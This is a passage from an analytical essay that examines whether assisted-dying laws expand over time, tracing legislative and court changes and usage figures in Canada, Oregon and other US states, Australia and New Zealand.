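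The rules for children are also narrower than those for adults. They require the child to be dying, and a prosecutor still decides on every case. The government had expected five to ten cases a year. Doctors reported the first case at the end of 2025, and none involving newborns that year.

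## Canada: one criterion removed, another expansion postponed

The Netherlands and Belgium have rarely changed their written criteria for adults, but Canada removed a central one within five years of passing its first national law on medical assistance in dying (MAID). That law covered only people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable", a condition Parliament dropped in 2021. Parliament also scheduled a second expansion, to people whose only medical condition is a mental illness, but has postponed it twice. In November 2026 members of parliament (MPs) voted by a wide margin to advance a bill that would cancel this expansion.

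### The Supreme Court and the first law

The sequence began with *Carter v. Canada* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a complete ban on assisted dying violated the right to life, liberty and security of the person in Canada's constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026), a report by Parliament's Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying, the ruling covered competent adults who consent and whose "grievous and irremediable medical condition" causes enduring, intolerable suffering. That wording did not require the patient to be dying. Kay Carter, whose family brought the case, had spinal stenosis, which is painful and disabling but not usually fatal.

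The federal government had defended the ban with a slippery slope argument. The trial judge, who heard evidence from the Netherlands, Belgium and Oregon, found that careful safeguards could protect vulnerable people, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding. The Court added that its reasons would not cover some controversial Belgian cases, including those involving minors or psychiatric disorders.

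That reassurance lasted fifteen months. The Court had given Parliament a year to write a law, then extended the deadline by four months and let patients apply to judges in the meantime. In one of those applications, *E.F.*, the Court of Appeal of Alberta held in May 2016 that the Carter criteria could apply to people with psychiatric conditions.

In June 2016, Parliament passed Bill C-14, which was narrower than the ruling. Patients had to be in an advanced state of irreversible decline, and their natural death had to be reasonably foreseeable. The Senate voted to delete the second condition, but the House of Commons restored it, although critics warned that it might not survive a constitutional challenge. Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-14* (2016) also ordered reviews of whether to extend assisted dying to mature minors, to requests made in advance, and to people whose only condition is a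 mental illness. These extensions were therefore under consideration from the start, though ordering a review did not commit Parliament to adopting them.

The courts soon interpreted "reasonably foreseeable" broadly. In *A.B. v. Canada* (2017), an Ontario judge ruled that a 77-year-old woman with severe osteoarthritis met the condition. The judge held that death need not be imminent and that doctors need not estimate how long the patient has left.

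### Truchon and Bill C-7

Jean Truchon had cerebral palsy and Nicole Gladu had post-polio syndrome. Both lived in Quebec, and neither could get MAID because they were not close to death. In *Truchon* (2019), Justice Christine Baudouin of the Quebec Superior Court ruled in their favour, holding that the federal condition violated their Charter rights to equality and to life, liberty and security. She also struck down Quebec's own requirement that patients be at the end of life.

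A trial court's ruling applies only in its own province, and the federal government could have appealed. Instead, it changed the law for the whole country through Bill C-7. In a parliamentary speech republished on openparliament.ca, a government speaker presented the bill as a way to keep the rules consistent across Canada.

Bill C-7 took effect in March 2021 and created two routes to assisted dying. Track 1 is for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, and Track 2 is for people whose natural death is not. According to the *Legislative Summary of Bill C-7*, the bill gave Track 2 its own safeguards and changed those for people who were already eligible. The table shows the main changes.

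| Safeguard | Everyone, 2016 | Track 1, since 2021 | Track 2, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Two independent practitioners | Same | Two independent practitioners, who must consult an expert in the patient's condition if neither is one |
| Witnesses to the written request | Two | One, who may be a paid care worker | Same as Track 1 |
| Waiting period | Ten clear days, with exceptions | None | At least 90 days for the assessment, with an exception if the patient is about to lose capacity |
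| Consent immediately beforehand | Required | An approved patient at risk of losing capacity can waive it in a written agreement that sets a date | Required |
| Alternatives | Practitioners tell the patient how else the suffering could be relieved | Same | Practitioners must also offer consultations with relevant services, and agree that the patient has seriously considered the alternatives |

Bill C-7 widened the criteria, loosened the procedure for people who already qualified, and imposed stricter checks for the newly eligible. The Truchon ruling explains only the wider criteria. No court had told Parliament to abolish the ten-day wait or the second witness.

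Those changes resulted from experience with the law. Clinicians told the government that the wait prolonged suffering for people who had already made up their minds. Some patients refused pain relief so that they would still be able to consent on the day. Others chose to die early. Audrey Parker, a Halifax woman with cancer, died in November 2018, sooner than she wanted, because she feared losing the capacity to confirm her request. Her case became the standard argument for the waiver. This fits Volokh's political power mechanism, because in 2015 no patients, families or clinicians had experience of the law and could lobby to change it.

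### A sunset clause on a restriction

As first drafted, Bill C-7 excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness and set no end date for the exclusion. Many senators thought this was discriminatory, and the Senate amended the bill to end the exclusion after eighteen months. The Commons accepted an end date but lengthened the period to two years.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Legislators usually attach one to a new power, so the power ends if they do nothing. In Bill C-7 they attached one to an exclusion that limited eligibility, so the law would widen if Parliament did nothing. Supporters of the exclusion had to get new legislation through both houses by 17 March 2023 to keep it.

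Parliament has extended the exclusion twice. Bill C-39 became law on 9 March 2023, eight days before the exclusion would have ended, and extended it by a year. Bill C-62 became law on 29 February 2024, seventeen days before the new end date, and extended it to 17 March 2027. Parliament delayed the expansion the second time because the health system was not ready, as the joint committee had concluded that January. The expansion was still planned.

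Most MPs were willing to delay the expansion, but there was not yet a majority for ruling it out. In October 2023 they rejected a private member's bill to keep mental illness out of MAID by 167 to 150, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-314*. Four months later they passed the three-year postponement by 272 to 32, according to openparliament.ca's *3rd reading and adoption of Bill C-62*. Only the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, voted against it.

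Some provinces have passed stricter rules than the Criminal Code's. They can do this because the federal law only protects practitioners from prosecution and gives nobody a right to MAID. Quebec prohibited MAID for mental disorders in June 2023, with an exception for neurocognitive disorders such as dementia. Alberta passed a law in May 2026 that would also rule out MAID for mental illness alone. The law, which was not yet in force when the committee reported, would undo Track 2 in Alberta by limiting eligibility to people likely to die within twelve months.

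### The committee's report and Bill C-41

Bill C-62 required a further review before the new deadline. A joint committee held six meetings in spring 2026 and heard 44 witnesses. In June it made one recommendation, which was to "indefinitely" exclude people whose sole condition is a mental illness.

The case for the exclusion had changed by then. Sarah Lawley, a health department official, told the committee that, apart from Quebec and Alberta, the vast majority of provinces and territories were preparing to be ready by March 2027. Lack of readiness was therefore a weaker reason for another delay than it had been in 2024. The more lasting objections concerned problems of medical judgement that more time for training would not necessarily solve. In a debate reproduced in openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)*, Tamara Jansen, a Conservative MP who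 opposed the expansion, argued that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict which patients will never recover, although the law requires the condition to be irremediable. She also argued that they cannot easily tell a request for MAID from the suicidal thinking they are trained to treat.

Three of the committee's five senators dissented. Their *Dissenting Report* (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026) called the process "highly irregular and flawed", criticised the quality of the research evidence before the committee, and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. The Bloc Québécois also dissented. Four of the five senators had also dissented from the 2024 report. Throughout this dispute, appointed senators have pressed for expansion more than elected MPs have.

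In October 2026 MPs again rejected a private member's bill to make the exclusion indefinite. Jansen's bill lost by 187 to 141, according to the House of Commons' *Votes*. The result doesn't necessarily show support for expansion, because the justice minister had announced plans for a government bill minutes earlier, according to *Bill C-41*, a newspaper column by the Conservative MP Falk (2026). Liberals could therefore oppose Jansen's bill while expecting to vote for their own version.

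The government introduced that version, Bill C-41, on 27 October. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), a statement on the bill's implications for Charter rights, the bill would remove the sunset clause and leave the mental illness exclusion in force, rather than extend it again. It would also tighten the existing rules by specifying that a person with both a physical and a mental illness cannot use the mental illness to meet any part of the "grievous and irremediable" test.

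The same bill would widen the law by permitting advance requests. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) gives the example of a person newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease who describes the circumstances in which they would want MAID later. Even if all those circumstances arose, the person would also have to be suffering intolerably at the time they receive it. Advance requests would be available only in provinces and territories that pass their own legislation for them.

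Quebec legislated for advance requests in June 2023, although the federal Criminal Code did not allow them. It began accepting them in October 2024, after telling prosecutors not to charge doctors who followed the provincial rules. In *Breaking down Bill C-41*, from the newsletter *MAiD in Canada*, Magennis and Carlson (2026) find that the federal bill closely follows Quebec's law. However, the bill has no equivalent of Quebec's "trusted third person", who alerts clinicians to the request, and would not require clinicians to check the register for a request. Magennis and Carlson worry that clinicians will overlook some requests, the opposite of most critics' concern.

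Advance requests are the closest thing in the Canadian record to a slope of small, similar steps. In 2016 patients had to confirm their consent immediately before MAID. In 2021 Parliament let dying patients who already had approval waive that confirmation for an agreed date. Quebec then let people give consent years before they would qualify, and C-41 would offer the other provinces the same choice. At each step, lawmakers could point out that they had already accepted consent given in advance.

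Bill C-41 is not yet law. MPs approved it in principle on 17 November by 225 to 89 and sent it to the justice committee, according to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026). Nearly 40 Conservatives voted in favour. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that Marcus Powlowski, the Liberal who had co-chaired the joint committee, joined Conservatives in asking the government to split the bill, because MPs who wanted the exclusion but opposed advance requests had to accept both or neither. On 2 December the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, which opposes assisted dying, announced a press conference on the bill for the next day in *Bill C-41, “Medical Assistance in Dying Safeguards Act* (2026). There was no sign of a final Commons vote by then, and the Senate,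 which added the sunset clause, must also approve the bill. If the bill does not become law and Parliament passes nothing else, the exclusion will end on 17 March 2027.

### What the numbers show

Canada recorded 1,018 assisted deaths in 2016, when the federal law was in force for only half the year. In 2024 it recorded 16,499, or 5.1 per cent of all deaths. Canada took eight years to reach that share, which is between the latest figures for Belgium and the Netherlands, whose laws are more than two decades old.

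Vachon (2026), in *Canada’s MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning*, a commentary from the Christian think tank Cardus, attributes a significant increase in deaths to the loosening of the law in 2021. The timing and the breakdown of cases suggest that the wider criteria played a smaller role. According to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), assisted deaths grew by 36.8 per cent between 2019 and 2020, before C-7 passed, and by 6.9 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Annual deaths rose by roughly 8,900 between 2020 and 2024, from about 7,600. Track 2 accounted for 732 deaths in 2024, only about 8 per cent of that rise. The rest of the rise was among people whose deaths were reasonably foreseeable.

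The lighter procedure may have contributed to that growth. Of the 22,535 requests reported in 2024, 4,017 ended with the person dying of another cause before receiving MAID. Because so many applicants are near death, abolishing the ten-day waiting period probably turned some natural deaths into assisted ones, which would raise the count without changing who is eligible. The annual totals don't show how much of the growth came from this effect.

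Health Canada thinks the numbers may be starting to stabilise but says it will take several more years to be sure. National figures for 2025 would help, but Health Canada does not appear to have published them yet. The 2024 statistics were the latest available when *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (Ireland, 2026) reviewed them in June.

Track 2 makes up 4.4 per cent of all cases, far below the 24.9 per cent of Belgian patients in 2025 who were not close to death. The categories do not match exactly. After *A.B.*, a Canadian doctor can place a patient on Track 1 without expecting death within any particular period, so Track 1 is broader than "terminally ill" and might include some patients who would count as not close to death in Belgium.

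The data on disadvantage are mixed. Health Canada finds that people who receive MAID do not come disproportionately from poorer areas, but it advises caution because it has data only on neighbourhoods, not on each patient's income. Among Track 2 patients who answered a question about disability, 61.5 per cent said they had a disability, compared with 31.6 per cent on Track 1. Some difference is expected because Track 2 is for people with serious long-term conditions, and the difference can't show whether poor housing or support influenced anyone's request.

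### How well the checks work

Canada's provinces are mainly responsible for oversight, most of which takes place after the patient has died. Before that, the two assessors do the checking. In 2024 they found 1,327 people ineligible, 24.2 per cent of them on Track 2. That implies about 320 refusals on Track 2, compared with 732 assisted deaths, and about 1,000 on Track 1, compared with nearly 15,800. Excluding people who withdrew or died first, assessors refused roughly 30 per cent of Track 2 applicants and 6 per cent of Track 1 applicants. Track 2's heavier checks are evidently more than a formality, although the figures don't measure how many of the approvals were right.

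Provincial reviewers look for errors the assessors missed. Quebec's Commission on End-of-Life Care examines every assisted death in the province. For 2021–22 it found that 15 of 3,663 deaths, about one in 240, had not complied with the rules. Some cases involved procedural failures, but in others the patient's illness did not meet the criteria. The rate is much higher than the one in 1,600 that Dutch committees found in 2025. Quebec's doctors may be less careful or its commission more demanding, and the Dutch committees also apply different standards.

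In Ontario, the chief coroner's office reviews every assisted death. Alexander Raikin, a critic of MAID at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative American think tank, obtained the office's internal documents and wrote about them in *The New Atlantis* in 2024. They recorded 428 possible criminal violations since 2018, none of which the office had referred to the police. Ontario had well over 15,000 assisted deaths in those years, so the possible violations amount to less than 3 per cent of that number.

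"Possible criminal violation" covers errors of very different kinds. Under the federal law it can be an offence to provide MAID without the required witness or to fail to tell the pharmacist what a prescription is for. The total could rise by one whether a practitioner made a paperwork error, such as telling the pharmacist late, or approved someone who was incapable of consenting and who died without qualifying for MAID. A count that mixes these errors can't show whether practitioners are keeping to the limit, and a low rate of referral to the police could reflect either leniency or mostly trivial errors. British Columbia's health ministry has a similar unit that checks practitioners' forms after each death, and its error counts would also need to be separated by type before they could be used to measure wrongful approvals.

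Detailed case reviews are more informative. Jansen described several in Parliament from Ontario's MAID Death Review Committee, an expert group that advises the coroner. In one, a man with cancer was delirious and heavily sedated, and his medical team believed he could no longer make major decisions. By her account, an assessor took a faint movement of his lips as consent, and he died the same day. In another, a woman said she wanted palliative care, but her exhausted husband arranged an urgent assessment, and two assessors approved her the next day.

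If Jansen's summaries are accurate, these were failures over capacity and consent, the law's core requirements. They also occurred among patients who were dying or very ill, so a stricter rule on mental illness or on Track 2 would not have prevented them. The committee selects cases for the problems they raise, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. They also don't show that oversight has weakened, because nobody reviewed cases in this way in the law's first years.

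### What caused the widening

The first step that mattered was the Carter ruling, whose wording already covered most of what Bill C-7 allowed in 2021. If Parliament had passed nothing in 2016, the ruling would have taken effect as written, and people who were not dying could have qualified at once. Bill C-14 delayed their access by about five years. The legal record therefore doesn't fit a simple slippery slope story, in which Parliament admitted the dying in 2016, grew used to that, and then admitted everyone else in 2021.

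Equality reasoning still contributed to the change. The Supreme Court decided Carter on the right to life, liberty and security and left the equality question open. C-14 then admitted some people with intolerable suffering and excluded others, a distinction Justice Baudouin found discriminatory. This is close to the judicial form of Volokh's equal-treatment mechanism. But the outcome also depended on the government, which could have appealed if it wanted to keep the limit. Nobody knows what the Supreme Court would have decided.

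Mental illness is the better test of how strong equality reasoning is, because that reasoning again favoured wider access and politicians resisted. The Alberta judges in *E.F.*, the senators who wrote the sunset clause and the Bloc Québécois all thought, for somewhat different reasons, that a psychiatric diagnosis alone should not disqualify a patient. Parliament kept the exclusion anyway. The difference may be that no court has yet ruled against it. Dying With Dignity Canada, which campaigns for wider access, and two people with mental illnesses began a constitutional challenge in 2024, and C-41 would not stop a court from striking the exclusion down.

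Momentum explains less of what happened. It was strong in early 2021, when the government accepted the Senate's sunset clause within weeks, before any expert panel had worked out suitable safeguards. If each success reliably made the next one easier, the 2023 deadline should have passed without trouble. Instead, the approaching deadline, after which doctors would have to decide actual cases, drew attention to the practical difficulties and led most parties to support a delay.

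Rising demand did not drive the main change in the criteria either. Two patients brought the Truchon case, and few people have used the route it opened. Quebec has one of the highest rates of assisted death in the world, yet it banned MAID for mental disorders before the federal government moved to do so indefinitely. Demand had more influence on procedure, through the patients and clinicians who objected to the ten-day wait. It probably also helped the case for advance requests, which many people want because they fear dementia. The Bloc introduced a federal bill in 2024 to protect provincial schemes like Quebec's, and C-41 takes up the idea. By then MPs were being asked to accommodate a practice that one province had already begun, which is easier to agree to than a new one.

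### Two readings of the 2026 reversal

Opponents of the slippery slope argument can cite Bill C-41 as proof that a country can stop expanding assisted dying. The law had set a date for extending MAID to mental illness, the change would have taken effect by default, and most provinces were preparing for it. But Parliament postponed it twice and is now close to cancelling it, while Quebec and Alberta have legislated their own limits. Anyone who predicted in 2021 that MAID for mental illness was unavoidable has so far been wrong, and many of the people who stopped it had supported the earlier laws.

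Critics of MAID can answer that the exclusion only restores what the government proposed in 2020. C-41 does not bring back the requirement that death be foreseeable, the ten-day wait or the second witness, and it adds advance requests. On this reading, the debate has moved to a new boundary, and few members of the federal Parliament still defend the old one. Supporters have needed two emergency postponements to keep even the new boundary, and a single court ruling could remove it.

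The critics are right that federal law has loosened. It admits more people than it did in 2016 and requires less of those who are dying, and both will still be true if C-41 passes. But the critics also treat the exclusion as a temporary pause in this loosening, and there is little evidence for that yet. To support their claim, a court would have to overturn the exclusion, or a later Parliament repeal it, for reasons that depend on what Canada had already allowed. If the Senate does not pass C-41 before the March deadline, eligibility will expand because of how legislators drafted one clause in 2021, against the expressed wishes of most of the MPs who voted in November.

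## Oregon and the laws modelled on it: the same core limit with fewer checks

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, admits only adults with a terminal illness that doctors expect to cause death within six months. Canada removed a limit of this kind in 2021. Oregon's lawmakers have never changed theirs, but they have made the law's other checks easier to pass, and so have several of the American states that copied Oregon. In Australia and New Zealand, later laws have tended to be looser than the earliest ones, and the first Australian state to legalise has now loosened its law to match its neighbours'.

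### What changed in Oregon

Oregon's Act requires two doctors to confirm that the patient is eligible and capable of deciding. The patient must perform the final act, so the law permits assisted suicide but not euthanasia.

In 2005 the legal philosopher John Finnis told a House of Lords committee that if the rest of the United States adopted Oregon's regime, it would "soon prove impracticable to hold the line" and the country would move towards the Dutch practice of euthanasia. Finegan (2024) recounts the exchange in *Assisted Suicide and Slippery Slopes*. He chairs the governing board of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute in Oxford that opposes assisted dying, but he concedes that Oregon's stability challenges the empirical version of the slippery slope argument. Twenty years after the forecast, every American state with such a law still required the patient to perform the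 final act and still used the six-month limit. Finnis gave no date and expected the change to be slower than in the Netherlands, so his forecast has not been disproved, but it gives less reason to refuse such a law the longer it goes unfulfilled.

One of Oregon's two important amendments to the Act, in force since 2020, exempts patients from the waiting periods if doctors expect them to live fewer than fifteen days after their first request. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 193 patients used the exemption in 2025, or 30 per cent of those who received a prescription. The median time between first request and death was 24 days that year, compared with 39 days for all deaths up to 2023.

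In 2023, legislators also dropped the rule that patients must live in Oregon. The state had already agreed to stop enforcing it after a Portland doctor sued, arguing that it unconstitutionally discriminated against citizens of other states. Prescriptions rose from 432 in 2022 to 561 in 2023, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026) attributes the increase largely to this amendment. That is hard to believe, because by the authority's own counts only 24 recipients in 2024 and 37 in 2025 lived outside the state. Unless far more came in 2023, the amendment explains only a small part of the rise of 129.

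Deaths under the Act rose from 16 in 1998 to 65 in 2010, 259 in 2020 and 421 in 2024. The latest figure, for 2025, is 400, about 1 per cent of all deaths in Oregon. The apparent fall may disappear as late reports arrive. Finegan gave 278 deaths for 2022 before that year's count was complete, and the authority now gives 305.

Most of this is growth in use. Deaths rose by 44 per cent in 2014 without any amendment, compared with a third in 2020, when the waiting-period exemption began. Some of the patients the exemption helped would otherwise have died before they could use the law.

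### Who counts as terminally ill

The statute defines a terminal disease as an "incurable and irreversible" one that will, "within reasonable medical judgment", cause death within six months. It doesn't say whether the patient must accept treatment that would prolong life. Someone with diabetes can live for decades with insulin but may die within weeks without it. An official at the Oregon Health Authority confirmed in writing that a patient who stops treatment and is then likely to die within six months can qualify. Care Not Killing, a British group that campaigns against assisted dying, published the official's statement in 2018.

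Finegan presents this as a possible widening of the limit in practice. But he accepts that it is a reasonable reading of the text and cites no earlier official statement that excluded such patients, so the law may always have been this broad. His other evidence is the changing mix of illnesses. Cancer accounted for an average of 81 per cent of deaths between 1998 and 2007, but 61 per cent in 2025. Recent reports have also listed conditions that few people would call terminal, such as arthritis, a hernia and anorexia.

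These unusual conditions are rare, accounting for about eight deaths a year in 2020 and 2021 on Finegan's own list. After cancer, the most common diagnoses in 2025 were neurological disease and heart disease, both often fatal. Cancer's share of assisted deaths has also fallen in Belgium, where the law has no six-month limit, so the fall in Oregon may come from wider demand rather than a looser reading of that limit.

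Nobody in Oregon checks the prognosis after the two doctors have given it. The health authority has told Irish legislators that it does not investigate whether patients met the criteria. In 2025, 24 of the 400 people who died under the Act had lived more than six months after receiving their prescription, which shows that their prognosis was wrong. No one can know how long patients who died under the Act within six months would otherwise have lived, so the known errors, 4.7 per cent of all deaths under the Act since 1998, are a minimum.

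Other figures suggest that assessments have become quicker. In 2025 the median patient had known the prescribing doctor for four weeks, compared with nine weeks for deaths up to 2023. Doctors referred two patients for psychiatric evaluation in 2025, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent in the earlier period. One doctor wrote 101 of the year's 637 prescriptions. Weaker checks would produce figures like these, but the figures don't prove that the checks catch less, because a specialist may assess patients better than a family doctor who sees one such request in a career. Oregon collects no data that could settle the question.

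Finegan also worries about why patients ask for assisted death. He notes that the share who named being a burden on others among their concerns rose from an annual average of 34 per cent in 1998–2002 to 53 per cent in 2018–2022. It then fell to 41 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2025.

### Lighter procedure across the American states

The states that followed Oregon at first copied its law closely, and none of them amended their own laws until 2019. Jones (2025), in *Slippery slopes down under*, counts nine amendments in seven states since then. Jones directed the Anscombe Bioethics Centre until 2025, and his article is the most detailed case for erosion in these laws. Eight of the nine amendments loosened a rule or put new duties on doctors and institutions that object. Six shortened or waived a waiting period, three gave nurse practitioners a role, and two ended a residency rule. The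 ninth, in New Mexico, strengthened the rights of doctors who object. None of the nine changed the six-month limit.

California's 2021 amendment cut the wait between a patient's two spoken requests from fifteen days to 48 hours. The state's 2015 law legalising assisted dying had a sunset clause, under which it would lapse at the start of 2026. The 2021 amendment also moved that date to 2031, and a 2025 bill removed it. In California, unlike in Canada, inaction would have ended the law, which gave opponents the easier task. This helped them little, because supporters had a comfortable majority and acted years before each deadline. The need to renew the law also gave supporters an occasion to shorten the wait.

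One reason the checks were loosened while the core limit stayed in place is that the people a waiting period harms are easier to identify than the people it protects. Those harmed are patients who already qualify, and their families and doctors can describe what the delay did to them. It is hard to tell, even afterwards, which patients would have changed their minds or were under pressure. Jones makes a similar complaint about Australia, where he thinks defenders of each safeguard have had to show what specific abuse would follow without it, although coercion often goes unreported.

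The six-month limit has been better protected than the residency rule. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the Constitution contains no right to assisted suicide, so American judges have had no basis for doing what the Quebec court did in *Truchon*. The residency rule was vulnerable to a constitutional claim about equal treatment, and it was dropped soon after someone brought one. Six months is also a familiar figure to doctors, because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, uses it to decide who can receive hospice care. In 2025, 92 per cent of the people who died under Oregon's Act were in hospice care.

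A firm limit of this kind also seems to keep the number of assisted deaths down. California and Canada have similar populations, and both began allowing assisted dying in 2016. By the end of 2021, California had recorded 2,422 assisted deaths and Canada 31,664. Jones attributes the gap to California's six-month limit and its rule that patients must take the lethal drugs themselves. Differences between the two health systems may also contribute, but a ratio of thirteen to one is hard to explain unless the laws played a part.

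### How the laws loosened as they spread

A limit can also change from one jurisdiction to the next without any legislature amending its own law. Each new jurisdiction can copy an existing law, drop the parts that attracted complaints, and pass a version that the next one copies. Volokh's mechanisms mostly concern a single electorate taking successive steps. Here the steps are taken by different electorates, and the later ones never agreed to the original limit.

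In 2017, Victoria became the first Australian state to legalise assisted dying. By mid-2022 the other five states and New Zealand had passed laws, and the Australian Capital Territory followed in 2024. The Northern Territory is now the only Australian state or territory without a law. It had one in the 1990s until the federal parliament overrode it, and the Northern Territory of Australia's *Rights of the Terminally Ill Bill 2026* (2026) would legalise the practice again. The table draws on Jones and shows each law as first passed.

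| Law | Death expected within | When a clinician may perform the final act | Minimum wait, first to final request | May doctors raise the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2017 | 6 months, or 12 for neurodegenerative disease | Only if the patient physically can't | 9 days | No |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 6 months | Whenever the patient chooses | None | No |
| Western Australia, 2019 | As Victoria | If it suits the patient better | 9 days | Yes |
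| Tasmania, 2021 | As Victoria, with exceptions | If it suits the patient better | Two waits of 48 hours | Yes |
| South Australia, 2021 | As Victoria | Only if the patient physically can't | 9 days | No |
| Queensland, 2021 | 12 months | If it suits the patient better | 9 days | Yes |
| New South Wales, 2022 | As Victoria | At the doctor's discretion | 5 days | Yes |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2024 | No set time | Whenever the patient chooses | None | Yes |

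The newest law is clearly looser than the oldest, but the laws in between did not loosen steadily. The second law, New Zealand's, had the strictest time limit and no waiting period. South Australia largely copied Victoria's law, and New South Wales's law was stricter than Queensland's.

Jones also lists 21 safeguards and plots how many each law contains against the date it passed. The count falls over time, but his method makes a fall likely. Victoria's law contained 19 of the 21, so later laws could score at most two higher but could score much lower. A new check invented by a later state would count only if Jones had put it on his list. He did include one such check, Tasmania's rule that both assessing practitioners must have experience of the patient's disease.

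Jones's explanation of how each step led to the next is more persuasive than his count. Victoria allowed twelve months for neurodegenerative disease because lawmakers thought death was harder to predict in such cases, and because patients might lose the capacity to decide. It then seemed unfair to refuse a cancer patient with the same life expectancy, and Queensland adopted twelve months for everyone. Then it seemed unfair to exclude people who were approaching death without a clear timetable, and the Australian Capital Territory dropped the time limit. At each stage, an exception to the previous rule became an argument against that rule. This is Volokh's equal-treatment mechanism working across borders, although Jones infers it from the content of the laws and the general argument about "barriers to access", not from what legislators said in each debate.

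He also argues that weaker checks led to more deaths. Assisted deaths made up about 0.3 per cent of all deaths in Victoria's first year, compared with 1.6 per cent in Queensland's first full year. South Australia doesn't fit this argument well, because it kept most of Victoria's checks, yet its figure was 1.0 per cent, more than three times Victoria's and close to Western Australia's 1.1 per cent. Doctors and patients in the later states had already seen assisted dying in practice elsewhere, which could account for much of the difference.

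### Victoria changes its own law

In 2024 a South Australian minister, Kyam Maher, told British MPs that there was "absolutely no evidence" of a slippery slope in Australia. No Australian jurisdiction had amended its law by then. Victoria's parliament amended its law on 18 November 2025, and the changes take effect on 19 April 2027.

The Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying* lists several changes that loosen the law and one that tightens it. Patients with any illness can qualify if they are expected to live no more than twelve months, and people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents can qualify after three years in Australia. The minimum wait falls from nine days to five, and patients with neurodegenerative disease who have between six and twelve months to live no longer need a third assessment of their prognosis. Doctors and some other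 health workers may raise the subject themselves, and patients can choose, in consultation with their doctor, whether a clinician administers the drug. The stricter rule bars health practitioners from providing assisted dying to a relative or to anyone from whose death they would benefit.

The Premier of Victoria (2025) announced that the reforms brought the state into line with some others "while keeping the existing safeguards in place". The reforms kept the requirements that the patient decide freely and have the capacity to do so, but they did not keep the nine-day wait or the third assessment, which were also safeguards.

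A library briefing from the Parliament of Victoria (2025) attributes the calls for reform to access in Victoria having become "comparatively more restricted" than elsewhere. Laws elsewhere had changed while Victoria's limits stayed the same, so its cautious first law now looked like an anomaly. Evidence that the law was failing does not seem to have been the main cause. The Victorian Department of Health's *Voluntary assisted dying five-year review* found that it was working as intended and, according to Jones, recommended no amendments.

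Victoria's amendments leave out two proposed expansions. In December 2024, a coroner asked legislators to consider allowing assisted dying for people in irreversible decline who had no specific disease expected to kill them within six months. This followed eight suicides that the coroner linked partly to refused requests. Others wanted people with dementia to be able to request assisted dying in advance.

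Two other states have reviewed their laws and left them unchanged. WA Health (2024) reported that an expert panel found no need to amend Western Australia's Act. In New South Wales, the government's review, published around the start of December 2026, also recommended no change to the law, although assisted deaths had risen by 38 per cent in a year to 1,419. Go Gentle Australia's *NSW Review misses opportunity to improve VAD access and choice* objects that the state "now risks falling behind". Go Gentle campaigns for wider access, so its objection is good evidence that the limit held against organised pressure.

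These outcomes also weaken Jones's claim that a mandatory review can serve as a mechanism for expansion. Neither the New South Wales review nor Western Australia's led to a looser law, and Victoria loosened its law without a recommendation from its own review. Jones does have a point about how governments frame such reviews, since NSW Health's *NSW Voluntary Assisted Dying Legislative Review* ruled out in advance any discussion of whether to end assisted dying.

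### The dispute over New Zealand's six-month limit

New Zealand's Act began as a bill by David Seymour, leader of the free-market party ACT. About two-thirds of voters approved it in a 2020 referendum, and it took effect in November 2021. ACT now wants to remove the six-month limit. According to the party's *Strengthening End of Life Choice*, a bill by its MP Todd Stephenson would instead require an advanced, progressive condition that doctors expect to cause death. The Australian Capital Territory had used almost the same words.

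Stephenson's bill first appeared in September 2024. RNZ's *ACT MP seeks support for bill changing End of Life Choice Act* (2025) reports that he later redrafted it to include all 25 recommendations from the health ministry's first review of the Act. It was still waiting to be drawn from the ballot, the usual route for bills from individual MPs, when Parliament finished sitting before the 2026 election. It then lapsed, so Stephenson would have to enter it again.

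The argument continued after the election. *David Seymour accused of ‘betraying Kiwi voters’* (Robinson, 2026), an opinion piece with links to a Right to Life website, points out that Seymour put the six-month limit into the bill himself. In 2019 he had said publicly that there was too little support for anything wider. The official voter guide and the Yes campaign then both said the law would cover only people likely to die within six months. On this account, Seymour is now trying to remove the limit that reassured voters when they approved the law.

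In a statement published by ACT, Seymour says he had to accept the limit to get the bill passed, because Green MPs and others demanded it. He says it shuts out people whose suffering is just as real. By his account, doctors turn down about one in fifteen applicants because the applicant doesn't have an illness likely to kill them within six months. He suspects some of these people are terminally ill without a clear timetable, but he doesn't know how many.

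New Zealand is therefore a clear case of a limit that its main sponsor accepted only to win a majority. Such a limit can come under attack without anyone's values changing, because its sponsor never believed in it and will try again when the votes look better. The limit is still in force, and the voters and MPs who insisted on it can still defend it.

ACT also claims on its page that "none of the existing safeguards are being weakened". The bill would add training for practitioners and strengthen the registrar's oversight. But it would let patients who have chosen a date waive their final consent in case they lose capacity before then. This would remove a check at the last moment a patient could refuse.

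### Erosion or repair

Jones calls the Australian and New Zealand record "an archetypal example" of a slippery slope. He argues that anyone who treats assisted dying as ordinary health care will come to see every safeguard and eligibility criterion as a barrier to access. The same reasoning would then support allowing assisted dying for children, people with chronic illness and people with mental illness, as the Netherlands and Belgium do.

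Supporters describe the same changes as repairs. They say the first laws included untested checks, and that experience showed some of these kept out people the law was meant to help. *Life expectancy access rule expanded from six to 12 months*, published by Humanists UK, which campaigns for assisted dying, reports that Australia's college of general practitioners welcomed both the end of the ban on raising the subject and the longer time limit.

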